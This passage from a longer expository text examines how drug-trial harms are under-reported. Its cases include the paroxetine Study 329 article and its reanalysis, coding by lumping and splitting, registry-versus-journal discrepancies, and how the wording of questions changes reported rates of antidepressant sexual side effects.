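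This argument is weak. An investigator who expects depressed teenagers to become suicidal will tend to blame the depression, whether the patient takes paroxetine or placebo. Comparing randomized groups avoids relying on such judgements, and here the comparison pointed towards the drug as a cause. The published figures give a risk ratio of 5.1 for serious adverse events on paroxetine compared with placebo, with a confidence interval of about 1.2 to 23. If the drug had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 2%, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small numbers. The article contained no such test. The result is only suggestive, since the category mixes different events and the trial measured many other things, but it means the trial had not shown paroxetine to be well tolerated.

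For emotional lability alone, the risk ratio is 5.6, with a confidence interval from about 0.7 to 46. These data could not establish whether paroxetine made adolescents suicidal, yet the trial's published paper described its findings as evidence of safety.

### The 2015 reanalysis

In 2013 an international group of researchers began the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) project. They asked sponsors to publish missing trials and correct misleading reports, and encouraged outsiders to do so if the sponsors would not. After GSK did not offer to correct its article on Study 329, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues published their own analysis, *Restoring Study 329* (2015), which followed the company's original protocol.

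The researchers worked from the clinical study report, the data on individual participants and the case report forms. GSK had already put the clinical study report on its website, and after negotiation it gave them access to about 77,000 pages of case report forms through a remote computer system. Reading them all would have been a huge task, and the researchers used the forms of only 34% of the participants, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*, a discussion of how much trial data sponsors should release. Even so, the forms let them return to the doctors' descriptions and recode some events from labels like mood lability to suicidality.

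Le Noury and colleagues found what they called clinically significant increases in suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and in other serious adverse events, on paroxetine. They concluded that the drug was unsafe in this trial. Part of their evidence was already in the 2001 article, as the table above shows. They added a recount by clinical meaning, which classed an act as suicidal even if the company had filed it under mood.

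Le Noury and colleagues also concluded that paroxetine had not worked. The protocol had two main outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, a questionnaire on which a higher score means worse depression. The average score fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Keller and colleagues had also found no significant difference on either main outcome. Their claim that the drug was effective relied on four other measures, which Le Noury and colleagues could not find in any version of the protocol. According to the company's clinical study report, the measures came from an analysis plan written about two months before the researchers learned who had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that plan but did not receive it.

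This failure also affects how the harms should be judged. Doctors may accept some risk of a serious side effect from a drug that relieves depression, but if the drug doesn't relieve it, no benefit offsets even a small risk.

The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Deciding whether an ambiguous act was suicidal requires judgement, and some of the people making these decisions had taken sides in lawsuits over paroxetine. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that David Healy, who helped analyse the harms, had been an expert witness for people suing over the drug, and that a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse GSK documents in a class action over this trial. They acknowledged that readers might suspect them of bias, and released their data so that others could check the work. As with the rofecoxib lawsuits, some of the critics best placed to examine the records had worked for the company's opponents.

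Other trials had the same coding problem. *Duty to Warn*, a review that defends the FDA's warning about antidepressants and suicidal behaviour, cites Sharma and colleagues, who examined clinical study reports for paroxetine and three other antidepressants. They found events labelled "emotional lability" or "worsening depression" whose descriptions clearly recounted suicide attempts. The 2001 article also uses the label "worsening depression", for two serious events on paroxetine and one on placebo.

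### Replies, and a notice after 24 years

In correspondence that Le Noury and colleagues quote, GSK denied that the article was false, fraudulent or misleading and maintained that it "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". The company had already agreed, in 2012, to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges. These included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents, and allegations that the Study 329 article was misleading and that GSK had helped to prepare and distribute it.

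Le Noury and colleagues also call the article "largely ghostwritten", which its authors have denied. The article credits an outside writer with "editorial assistance" and lists two company employees among its 22 authors. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the reanalysis cites earlier researchers who concluded that Keller and colleagues had reversed their view on whether the suicidal events were related to paroxetine. In the article, Keller and colleagues defend their final view only by citing the investigators' judgements.

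For more than two decades, the journal put no warning on the article. On September 30, 2025, it published an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to doubts about an article while an investigation continues. The notice did not describe the doubts. Peter Doshi, who founded the RIAT project, complained about this omission to Retraction Watch, a news site that follows corrections in science (*Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). Keller did not respond to the site's request for comment.

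The timing suggests that a lawsuit prompted the notice. Three weeks earlier, George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of young people who died by suicide after taking paroxetine, had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. His later letter, *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (Murgatroyd, 2026), lists five unsuccessful requests for retraction between 2009 and 2023. The journal's owner described the notice as an interim measure and would not comment on the reasons for it.

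A judge dismissed the suit on March 24, 2026, without ruling on whether the article was misleading. He found that Murgatroyd had no right to sue under a consumer protection law because that law does not treat a journal article as a consumer good. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that the journal's own review was still open. Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* describes a second suit that Murgatroyd has since filed, for a corrective notice that buyers would see before they pay for the article. No retraction had been reported by early October 2026.

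### Splitting and lumping

"Emotional lability" is an example of lumping, in which one broad term covers events of very different severity. The opposite error, splitting, spreads one kind of harm over so many terms that each looks rare. Splitting is especially misleading in a table with a reporting threshold, such as the 5% threshold in the 2001 article. The next table uses invented numbers for a trial with 200 people in each group.

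| Coded term (invented data) | Drug | Placebo | In a table with a 5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 8 (4.0%) | 2 (1.0%) | No |
| Intentional self-injury | 7 (3.5%) | 2 (1.0%) | No |
| Intentional overdose | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | No |
| Suicide attempt | 4 (2.0%) | 1 (0.5%) | No |
| People with at least one of these events | 20 (10.0%) | 5 (2.5%) | Yes |

Every coded term is below 5%, so none of them would appear in the published table, and none of the four differences is statistically significant by itself. But 10% of the people on the drug had at least one of the events, four times the rate on placebo (confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.4). The sponsor could keep these events out of the table without miscoding any of them, simply by applying the threshold to each term separately.

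The last row is smaller than the sum of the others because some people had two kinds of event. On the drug, the four terms add up to 24, but only 20 people were affected. So readers cannot work out how many people were affected by adding up the lines of a split table, even if the article includes every line. They need data on individual participants or a combined count from the sponsor. Study 329 has the same problem. Hostility and emotional lability may both reflect agitation caused by the drug, and together they account for 13 entries on paroxetine and one on placebo, but the article does not show how many people had both.

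Lumping mild and severe events together can hide a severe harm, as another invented trial shows. Suppose that 12 of 200 people on a drug and 11 of 200 on placebo are recorded as having "emotional lability", so the groups look about the same. If six of the 12 people on the drug attempted suicide, while all 11 on placebo were only tearful, the similar totals hide a difference of six suicide attempts to none. By chance alone, all six attempts would fall in the same group, whichever it was, only about 3% of the time.

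Study 329 was less extreme, because the broad term hid how serious the events were but still showed an imbalance of six to one. More precise coding could also have removed the events from the table. The six cases on paroxetine were 6.5% of the group, just above the threshold. If the coder had given two of them a separate term, such as overdose, the remaining four would have been 4.3%, and neither term would have appeared. The safest course is to publish precise terms together with a combined count, and to choose the grouping before anyone knows which group had more events. Thresholds affect published tables in many other trials, as the next section shows by comparing gabapentin and quetiapine reports.

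### The FDA's blinded reclassification

The FDA faced the coding problem on a larger scale in 2003, when it began to review antidepressant trials in children and adolescents. It could not add up the companies' suicidal events because the companies had classified them differently. It asked them to search their records for any event that might be suicidal or self-injurious and to send a description of each. Columbia University then had a panel of suicide experts classify the descriptions without knowing which treatment each patient had taken, so their opinions about the drugs could not influence the coding. This is an advantage over both the company's analysis and an analysis by its critics.

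The experts had to separate suicide attempts from suicidal thoughts, and both from self-harm without any wish to die. *Suicidality and divalproex sodium*, which applied the FDA's later method for epilepsy drugs, illustrates the distinctions. Shallow cuts made to relieve distress count as self-injury without suicidal intent. Accidents and purely psychiatric or medical symptoms share a category for events that show no sign of suicidality or deliberate self-harm. Events with too little information to classify are kept separate. If a patient had several events, the analysts counted only the most severe, which avoids the double counting in the invented table above.

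*Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) reported the FDA's results. The data covered about 4,600 patients in 24 trials, 23 of them from companies' development programmes. Across all the drugs and illnesses, the risk ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.95, with a confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. For SSRIs in trials of depression, it was 1.66 (1.02 to 2.68). About 4% of patients on an antidepressant had such an event, compared with 2% on placebo, or one additional patient for every 50 treated. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

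Only one of the trials had a statistically significant result by itself. This is expected if antidepressants double the risk from 2% to 4%, because a trial with about 90 people per group, like Study 329, has at best about a one in ten chance of detecting that increase. The pooled estimate is also much lower than the ratio of 5.6 for emotional lability in Study 329. Chance probably explains much of that gap, so the trial should not be used to estimate how dangerous antidepressants are for adolescents in general.

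Reclassification can correct a misleading label only if the event was recorded and sent to the FDA. For similar reasons, *Duty to Warn* doubts that the FDA's process fully solved mislabelling, and uses Study 329 as its example. If companies missed events equally often in both groups, the pooled ratio would still be about right, but if they missed them more often in the drug group, the true ratio would be higher.

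However, Hammad and colleagues found no increase in suicidal thoughts among patients taking antidepressants when they looked at the depression questionnaires used in most of the trials. These questionnaires included a question about suicidal thoughts, which staff asked every participant at fixed times. This result deserves weight because asking everyone usually finds more events than waiting for complaints. Patients on the drugs may have reported more suicidal thoughts outside the questionnaires because they had more side effects and therefore talked to staff more often. Alternatively, a single question at a scheduled visit may miss impulsive acts between visits. The pooled data cannot show which explanation is right.

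In 2004 the FDA ordered a black box warning, its most prominent type, on antidepressant labels about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people who take the drugs. That warning was more than ten years old by the time of the reanalysis, so experts who spoke to Psychiatric News for *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* expected the new findings to have little effect on prescribing.

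The warning remains disputed. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, accept that there are legitimate concerns about these drugs in children, but conclude that the evidence shows no increase in completed suicide among younger people and an overall protective effect in adults. Their conclusion is compatible with the FDA's, because most people who have suicidal thoughts or harm themselves do not die by suicide. The trials provide little evidence about deaths, because a few thousand adolescents followed for a few weeks are far too few to show even a doubling or halving of suicide risk.

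## Gabapentin and quetiapine: the same trials in different reports

The adverse event table in the 2001 article on Study 329 listed only events that affected at least 5% of a group. Readers cannot tell how much such a table leaves out without a complete record of the trial, which often only the sponsor and regulators have. *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* (Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues, 2019) compared such records for some trials of two widely used drugs with other documents about the same trials. The drugs were gabapentin (Neurontin), an epilepsy drug also prescribed for nerve pain, and quetiapine (Seroquel), an antipsychotic also prescribed for bipolar depression.

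The researchers looked for randomized, placebo-controlled trials in adults and found 21 of gabapentin for nerve pain and 7 of quetiapine for bipolar depression. For each trial they gathered journal articles, conference abstracts, posters, registry entries and FDA reviews, and they asked the manufacturers for unpublished documents. They obtained 74 documents on gabapentin and 50 on quetiapine. Only eight were full clinical study reports, six on gabapentin and two on quetiapine. The researchers chose the two drugs partly because they could get unpublished documents, so the trials are not a random sample.

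The analysis covered events that trial staff collected passively, including answers to a general question about symptoms. All eight study reports appeared to list every type of event that staff had recorded, but no public document did so for any trial. Of the public documents, 27 on gabapentin and 28 on quetiapine gave no adverse event results, which is unsurprising for a conference abstract or a registry entry that predates the results.

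The gaps included serious adverse events. According to a companion paper, *Harms are assessed inconsistently and reported inadequately Part 2*, no public document contained all the serious adverse events recorded in the unpublished documents on the same trial. Checking every participant for an event did not ensure that it was reported publicly either. According to Part 1, the unpublished documents contained 636 numerical results on events that staff had checked for in this way, but the public documents did not mention most of those events.

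### How a reporting rule shortens the list

Many of the public documents stated a rule for choosing which events to report. Every rule set a minimum frequency, which ranged from 1% to 5% for gabapentin and was 5% or 10% for quetiapine. Some rules specified whether this frequency was measured among people on the drug, in any one group, or among all participants. For example, an event that affects 6% of people on the drug and 2% of an equally large placebo group would be reported if the threshold were 5% in any one group, but not if it were 5% of all participants, because its overall frequency is 4%. Some rules also required the event to be more common on the drug than on placebo, or at least twice as common.

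Mayo-Wilson and colleagues combined these elements into 45 possible rules and applied each to the eight complete study reports. The study report for one quetiapine trial listed 316 types of adverse event.

| Rule applied to the quetiapine trial | Types of event that a reader would see |
|---|---|
| No rule (clinical study report) | 316 |
| At least 1% of any group | 126 (40%) |
| At least 2% of any group | 67 (21%) |
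| At least 10% on quetiapine, and at least twice as common as on placebo | 5 (2%) |

Every public document on this trial that stated a rule used the one in the last row.

Such a rule has some merit. Most of the 316 types of event were probably rare, and many had nothing to do with quetiapine. A doctor may learn more from five clear effects than from a list that is pages long. A company that wanted to make its drug look harmless would also be unlikely to report only the events that were at least twice as common among patients taking it.

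However, the rule can hide harms that matter. Suppose 30% of people on a drug have headaches, compared with 18% on placebo. The drug gives a headache to about one extra person in eight, but the report would leave headaches out because 30% is less than twice 18%. The 10% minimum also removes rarer events, especially if coders have split one harm across several terms.

Reporting rules also distort reviews that combine several trials. Imagine ten trials of a drug that causes dizziness in 10% of patients, compared with 5% on placebo. By chance, some trials will record 8% or 9% on the drug and leave dizziness out. A reviewer who pools the published figures will then overestimate the risk, because those figures come only from trials in which dizziness was more common than average. If the true rate on the drug is 4%, hardly any trial will report dizziness and the reviewer will probably miss it.

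Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that, before seeing the results, anyone had chosen a rule for which adverse events to report. The study reports included the trial protocols, but no protocol specified how authors would select events for a journal article. Among the documents that gave adverse event results, 19 of 22 on quetiapine stated their rule, compared with 15 of 47 on gabapentin. Seven trials had several documents that stated rules, and in two of those trials the documents listed different events. In another trial, a public document omitted events that met its own rule.

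It is harder to say whether the missing events would have changed anyone's view of the drugs. *The Benefits and Challenges of Using Multiple Sources of Information*, a report on the wider project, found hundreds of adverse events that appeared only in unpublished documents. The project tested how the choice of documents affected the drugs' estimated benefits, but not their estimated harms. For gabapentin, the estimated pain relief varied by up to a third, while for quetiapine the estimated effect on depression hardly changed.

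Reviewers also select which harms to assess. *Harms in Systematic Reviews Paper 3* examined 70 reviews of gabapentin, which together assessed 97 specific harms. Of these, 55 appeared in only one review.

Publishing every event would not completely solve the problem, as Mayo-Wilson and colleagues acknowledge, because a sponsor could appear open by releasing a list so long that nobody finds the important entries. They suggest that researchers agree in advance on a core set of harms for each drug and report those in the article, with all other events in a public registry. Registries do not currently require every event to be posted. Under US law, sponsors must post all serious adverse events on ClinicalTrials.gov, but other events only if they affect more than 5% of a group, so the registry has a reporting threshold too.

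### Published and unpublished versions of other trials

The same pattern appears across medicine, not only with these two drugs. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, reviewed 28 studies that had compared published and unpublished information on harms. Eight of these matched published and unpublished documents about the same trials and checked which ones contained adverse event information. A median of 46% of the published documents did, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. Some of the studies counted only complete information, so some of the other 54% of published documents may still have mentioned harms.

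All eleven studies that counted the events themselves found more in the unpublished versions. A reader of only the published versions would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%. For serious events, the range was 2% to 100%. These figures may be too high for medicine as a whole, because researchers who find a large gap are more likely to publish it, and many of the studies concerned a single drug or class of drugs already under suspicion.

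Golder and colleagues also found 24 comparisons of a specific harm, such as death or suicide, or of a category of harm, such as respiratory events. The unpublished count was higher in 18 and equal in three. In the other three, all from the reanalysis of Study 329, the published article had more digestive or nervous system events. The reanalysis's recoding may have moved some events between categories.

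Although so many events had been missing, adding the unpublished data to 20 analyses that pooled several trials usually didn't change the direction or statistical significance of the result. Three increases in risk became statistically significant, and one was no longer significant. The main gain was precision, as the confidence interval narrowed in 15 of the 20 analyses.

Omitting cases of a harm can help a sponsor even when the same share is omitted from each group, because the estimate becomes less precise. Suppose a harm affects 40 of 1,000 people on a drug and 20 of 1,000 on placebo, a risk ratio of 2.0 with a confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.4. If the article omits 60% of the cases in each group, 16 and 8 remain. The ratio is still 2.0, but the interval now runs from about 0.9 to 4.7, so the authors can report no significant increase.

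Cancer drugs are a useful test because they are often toxic and doctors expect harms. *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* (Paludan-Müller, Créquit and Boutron, 2021) examined 42 randomized trials of 13 drugs whose makers had applied to the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator. The agency had begun to put study reports on its website, so the researchers could compare 37 of them with registry entries and articles.

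| Information available in cancer drug trials | Clinical study reports | ClinicalTrials.gov | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one serious adverse event | 37 of 37 | 36 of 36 | 16 of 32 |
| Patients with any adverse event | 37 of 37 | 0 of 36 | 13 of 32 |
| Patients with a severe, life-threatening or fatal event (grades 3 to 5) | 36 of 37 | 0 of 36 | 14 of 32 |
| Deaths due to adverse events | 34 of 37 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 32 |
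| Patients who stopped because of adverse events | 32 of 37 | 28 of 36 | 25 of 32 |

Half of the articles did not report how many patients had a serious adverse event, although the sponsor had the number. When both the study report and the article gave a figure, the number of patients with a serious event differed in 5 of 13 trials, and the number who stopped because of adverse events differed in 18 of 20. Paludan-Müller and colleagues recorded only whether the figures matched, so their results do not show whether the articles made the drugs look safer. The study reports were the fullest source, but they became public a median of 4.3 years after the trial's main completion date, compared with 2.2 years for the articles. The agency stopped publishing new study reports in December 2018 and had not resumed when the Paludan-Müller study was published.

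### Which source had the higher number

Three studies that compared articles with ClinicalTrials.gov recorded which way the two sources disagreed. In the largest, *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), Tang, Ravaud and colleagues drew a random sample of 300 late-stage drug trials with at least one serious adverse event in the registry, so no article could match the registry by reporting none. They found no article for 78 trials. Another 20 had an article that covered a different period or a different number of groups, which left 202 trials to compare.

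Of these 202 articles, 26 did not mention serious adverse events and four reported that there were none. For 12 of these 30 trials, the registry listed more than 10 serious events, and for six it listed more than 100. Another 33 articles gave incomplete figures. The remaining 139 gave a number for each group, and in 44 of them that number differed from the registry's. In 31 of those 44, the registry listed more events, usually at least 30% more in one of the groups.

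Two smaller studies used similar methods. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* (Strikić and Pranić, 2026) compared the registry entries for 68 trials of COVID-19 treatments with their journal articles. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues, 2026) did the same for 45 trials related to blood transfusion. The next table leaves out trials whose articles gave no usable number.

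| Study and what it counted | Higher in the registry | Higher in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: serious events | 31 | 13 (some may be mixed) |
| Strikić and Pranić: patients with serious events | 17 | 8 |
| Strikić and Pranić: patients with other events | 14 | 30 |
| Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and colleagues: serious events | 19 | 5 |
| Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and colleagues: patients with serious events | 12 | 9 |
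| Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and colleagues: other events | 8 | 6 |
| Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and colleagues: patients with other events | 4 | 9 |

If the disagreements were only copying errors, each source should have the higher number about equally often. For serious events, the splits were 31 to 13 and 19 to 5. A split at least as uneven as the first would arise by chance about 1% of the time, and the second less than 1% of the time. But the transfusion articles gave a higher number of patients with serious events almost as often as the registry did. They also mentioned deaths in 27 trials, compared with 20 in the registry. The registry had no separate field for deaths until 2017, which may explain part of that difference.

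For less serious events, the articles on COVID-19 treatments reported the higher number of patients about twice as often as the registry did. The 5% threshold probably explains some of this. The registry's total can omit a patient whose only adverse event fell below the threshold, while an article that counts everyone with any adverse event includes that patient.

The COVID-19 study's text contradicts its own table on which source had more patients with serious events. The table also lists 14 articles that omitted deaths, while the abstract gives 11. Some of those omissions were harmless, because the registry listed zero deaths for 21 of the trials. But the registry showed deaths in 47 trials and the articles reported them in only 42, so at least five articles left out deaths that the sponsor had posted. By the same reasoning, at least ten articles left out serious adverse events.

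### What could explain the differences

Lack of space is a fair reason to leave most of 316 types of event out of an article, but not the total number of serious adverse events, which takes one line. Tang and colleagues also searched the online supplements, which have plenty of room. Lack of space also cannot explain the four articles that reported no serious events when the registry contained some.

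Different cut-off dates can make two reports of a trial disagree without any dishonesty, but they can also favour the sponsor's drug, as they did in VIGOR. Tang and colleagues largely removed this explanation by excluding articles that covered a different period from the registry entry. In trials with several phases, they counted only events from the randomized, double-blind phase. A few mismatches could remain if, for example, a hospital's report arrived after the analysis for the article was finished. Strikić and Pranić used the version of the registry entry that existed when the article came out, so later corrections could not create a mismatch. Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and colleagues used the final registry entry, which may include events that were not yet known when the article was written. The cancer study did not match the documents by period of follow-up either.

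Differing definitions clearly explain some of the gaps. Of the 33 incomplete articles in Tang's sample, ten reported only serious events that the authors attributed to the drug or considered of special interest, and nine reported severe events instead of serious ones. (A severe headache may not be serious in the regulatory sense, but a mild stroke usually is.) Counting events instead of patients also matters, because one patient with three hospital stays adds three events. This may be why the transfusion registry entries had many more serious events than the articles but only slightly more patients.

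In cancer trials, someone also has to decide whether a patient died of an adverse event or of the cancer, and only 10 of the 37 study reports explained how. Paludan-Müller and colleagues suggest reporting thresholds as one reason for the mismatches they found. A threshold for listing types of event could explain differences between lists of events, but it should not change how many patients stopped treatment, the figure that differed most often.

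In the transfusion study, stated rules seem to explain only some of the omissions. In 18 trials, the article left out at least one less serious event that was in the registry. Four of those articles used a frequency threshold, and six reported only treatment-emergent events, meaning those that began or worsened after treatment started. Even if no article did both, neither rule explains the omissions in at least eight articles. Those omissions may still have innocent causes. Some may reflect confusing writing, since the two people who read the articles often disagreed at first about whether an article reported serious events at all (their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

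Selective omission, which means leaving out an event because it makes the drug look bad, is the hardest cause to establish. Sponsors who did this would produce the excess of serious events seen in the registry, but so would authors who summarize too briefly. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the treatment groups. If authors omit events selectively, the missing events should be more unevenly distributed between drug and placebo than the published ones.

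The closest thing to such a test is in the review by Golder and colleagues, which contains 24 pairs of risk estimates, each with one estimate from published trials and one from unpublished trials. In eight pairs the estimates pointed in opposite directions, but the unpublished trials did not consistently show the greater risk. This is evidence against the idea that sponsors routinely hide the events that most clearly show their drugs are harmful, but it is weak because the estimates were imprecise and the two in a pair often came from different trials. The eight gabapentin and quetiapine study reports contain the figures for a better test, but Mayo-Wilson and colleagues instead used them to count how many types of event would pass each rule.

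## Antidepressants and sexual side effects: asking patients or waiting for complaints

The clinical study reports for gabapentin and quetiapine appeared to list every type of event that staff had written down. But an event that a patient never mentioned would not appear in any document, published or unpublished. Trials can miss many sexual side effects of antidepressants this way, because many patients find the subject embarrassing and doctors often did not ask about it.

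### Two rates for the same side effect

SSRIs reached the market at the end of the 1980s. The product information for antidepressants listed the frequency of sexual dysfunction as 2% to 16%, a range that *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, a critical article on these drugs, attributes to trials run before approval. In *Incidence of Sexual Dysfunction Associated With Antidepressant Agents* (Montejo, Llorca and colleagues, 2001), Spanish psychiatrists interviewed 1,022 outpatients between 1995 and 2000, using a questionnaire about desire, orgasm, erection and lubrication, and found sexual dysfunction in 604 (59.1%).

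The questionnaire also asked whether patients had already told their doctor, and only 20.2% of those affected had. If the psychiatrists had waited for complaints, they would have recorded sexual dysfunction in about 12% of all patients, which is within the range in the product information. The difference in method could therefore explain the whole gap, even if the companies reported every event they recorded.

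Some of the extra cases were mild, and 27% of the affected patients were not bothered. But 38% of the affected patients were seriously considering stopping their drug. They made up about 23% of all patients in the study, so counting only these worst-affected patients still gives a rate above the official range.

Patients have also become more willing to report sexual side effects without being asked. *Frequency of Sexual Dysfunction in Patients Treated with Desvenlafaxine* reports that the share of affected patients who did so rose from 14% in 1997 to 20% in 2001 and 44% in 2019. At those rates, if trials only waited for complaints, a drug tested in 2019 would appear to cause about three times as many sexual problems as an equally harmful drug tested in 1997.

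How much sexual dysfunction patients report also depends on which direct questions they are asked. In *Antidepressant-associated sexual dysfunction in outpatients* (2025), about 35% of the women had raised the subject without being asked. When staff asked whether their sexual activity had changed since treatment began, 57% said yes. Based on their answers to detailed questions, 89% had at least mild dysfunction. The 89% may include problems that began before treatment, so it is a poor estimate of how much dysfunction the drugs caused.

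### Rates without a placebo group

Montejo and colleagues had no placebo group, a common weakness of studies that asked patients directly, and both patients and psychiatrists knew which drug each patient was taking. Depression itself often reduces sexual desire. The researchers themselves note that about 40% of men and 50% of women with major depression report problems with desire and arousal in the month before diagnosis. The study therefore accepted only people whose sexual function had been normal before they took an antidepressant, but judging this probably depended partly on patients' memories.

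The published entry criteria also included sexual dysfunction within two months of starting the drug. The psychiatrists cannot have required this of everyone, since 41% of the patients had no dysfunction. But if they were more likely to enrol patients who had problems, 59% is too high an estimate of how common dysfunction is.

The differences between drugs are more convincing than the overall rate. On the same questionnaire, 58% to 73% of patients taking one of the five SSRIs or venlafaxine, a related drug, reported sexual dysfunction. That compares with 24% on mirtazapine, 8% on nefazodone and 4% on moclobemide, which act on the brain in other ways. If depression or the questionnaire had produced most of the complaints, the rates on these three drugs should have been high too. However, the groups were small (only 26 people took moclobemide), and patients were not randomly assigned to the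 drugs.

Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold nefazodone, supported the symposium where the researchers presented the study. The company had a commercial reason to want patients asked carefully about a side effect that was worse with its competitors' drugs, just as Merck had reason to count ulcers carefully in VIGOR.

Placebo-controlled trials support the conclusion that SSRIs cause sexual problems, though often at lower rates. *Sexual dysfunction associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in adults with depression*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a 12-week trial by Fava that relied on patients' own reports. In that trial, 14 people on paroxetine (25%) reported sexual dysfunction, compared with four on fluoxetine (7%) and none on placebo. In the Spanish study, the rates were 71% on paroxetine and 58% on fluoxetine. Fluoxetine looked much safer than paroxetine when patients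 volunteered their complaints, but only somewhat safer when psychiatrists asked. The method may not explain all of the difference between the studies, because their patients also differed and the numbers in the trial were small.

Asking everyone does not guarantee that a trial will show the harm. The same review describes a trial by Khan of vilazodone, another antidepressant, in which 21 people on the drug had sexual dysfunction, compared with only one on placebo. Participants also completed a questionnaire on sexual functioning, and the average score improved slightly in both groups. Men improved by 0.6 points on vilazodone and 1.8 on placebo, and women by 1.9 and 2.3. These small differences in averages are compatible with serious harm to a minority, because most people's sex lives may improve as their depression lifts while a few get much worse. A count of people who got worse would have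 been more informative.

### An experiment with three kinds of question

Bent, Padula and Avins (2006) tested how the way patients are asked about side effects changes what they report. The experiment was part of a trial of saw palmetto, a herbal remedy for an enlarged prostate. According to MedPath's *Questioning Patients About Adverse Medical Events*, a copy of the experiment's registry entry, 214 men first took a placebo for a month, having been told it was a study drug. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups of about 70. One group got an open question about medical problems, another got an open question that defined what counted as a problem, and the third got a checklist of 53 common side effects.

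| Method | Men who reported at least one event | Events reported |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 14% | 11 |
| Open question with a definition | 13% | 14 |
| Checklist | 77% | 238 |

None of the men had taken saw palmetto yet, so it caused none of these events. They were all 50 or older, and many of their complaints were probably the aches and colds of an ordinary month. Others may have come from expecting side effects, a possibility that matters greatly in the dispute over statins.

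The experiment shows that a checklist can badly obscure a harm if researchers count everyone with any complaint. Suppose a drug gives one new symptom to one man in ten. The share of men with at least one event would rise only from 77% to about 79%, since most of those men would have had something to report anyway. Counting each symptom separately works much better. The 238 reports average four or five men per checklist item, or about 6% of the group. If the drug's symptom were typical, its frequency would rise from about 6% to 15%. However, this method requires 53 comparisons, of which two or three would be statistically significant by chance alone.

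As a compromise, the saw palmetto trial later had staff ask at each visit about "any significant medical illness" and give the symptom checklist only to men who said yes. This saves time, but a man who doesn't regard impotence as an illness won't get the checklist.

### Which events an open question misses

Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*, reviewed 33 studies that compared ways of asking people about adverse effects. People almost always reported more events when the questions were more specific. Where the reviewers could calculate a risk ratio between groups, people who got an open question were 0.12 to 0.64 times as likely to report an event as people who got a checklist. Most of the studies questioned the same people in several ways, so earlier questions could have influenced later answers. No study had an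 independent record of what had happened to the patients, so it is impossible to tell how many of the extra reports were accurate.

Suicide attempts were one exception. A trial in depressed adolescents switched between an open question and systematic questioning partway through, and recorded more attempts with the open question. The researchers did not assign the methods at random, so other changes in the trial may explain the difference. But the result resembles the puzzle in the FDA's antidepressant data, where adverse event reports showed an increase in suicidal thoughts and depression questionnaires did not.

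Some evidence suggests that patients answering an open question mention the problems that trouble them most, but they can also leave out severe ones. Ten studies compared the kinds of events that the same people reported in answer to different questions. In six of them, people tended to report the more severe or bothersome events in answer to the open question. But in a study of migraine drugs, 31 people (7.5%) rated an event as severe on a checklist after failing to mention it in answer to an open question.

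Even a checklist can miss a side effect that patients find embarrassing. In a trial of clomipramine, an older antidepressant, interviewers identified patients with sexual dysfunction caused by the drug. More than a third of them had not reported it on an earlier checklist. The problem worried them, and some were secretly reducing their dose to relieve it.

*How experiences become data* (2013), a study within two trials of malaria and HIV drugs, found that some participants did not report events because they had forgotten them or thought them irrelevant, and others because they feared the consequences. The study's checklists and interviews found additional events, but staff attributed none of them to the drugs. This is weak reassurance, since staff can misjudge the cause of an individual event, as Study 329 showed. The researchers also pointed out that a pooled analysis might show that some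 of the missed events were drug effects.

The wording of a question can add to the problem. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs* surveyed researchers about 39 malaria drug studies, seven of which used only general questions. One such question asked parents whether their child had experienced "any serious side effect from the drug". Before answering yes, a parent has to decide whether the event was serious and whether the drug caused it, both of which the trial should establish.

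### Missed events and background complaints

A hypothetical trial shows how each method affects the comparison between groups. In it, 200 people take a drug and 200 take a placebo, and the drug doubles the risk of sexual dysfunction from 15% to 30%.

| What staff record (invented data) | Drug | Placebo | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Risk difference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every real case | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) | 2.0 (1.35 to 2.96) | 15 points | about 95% |
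| One real case in five, from complaints | 12 (6%) | 6 (3%) | 2.0 (0.77 to 5.2) | 3 points | about 30% |
| Every real case, plus minor complaints from 40% of everyone else | 116 (58%) | 98 (49%) | 1.18 (0.98 to 1.42) | 9 points | about 45% |

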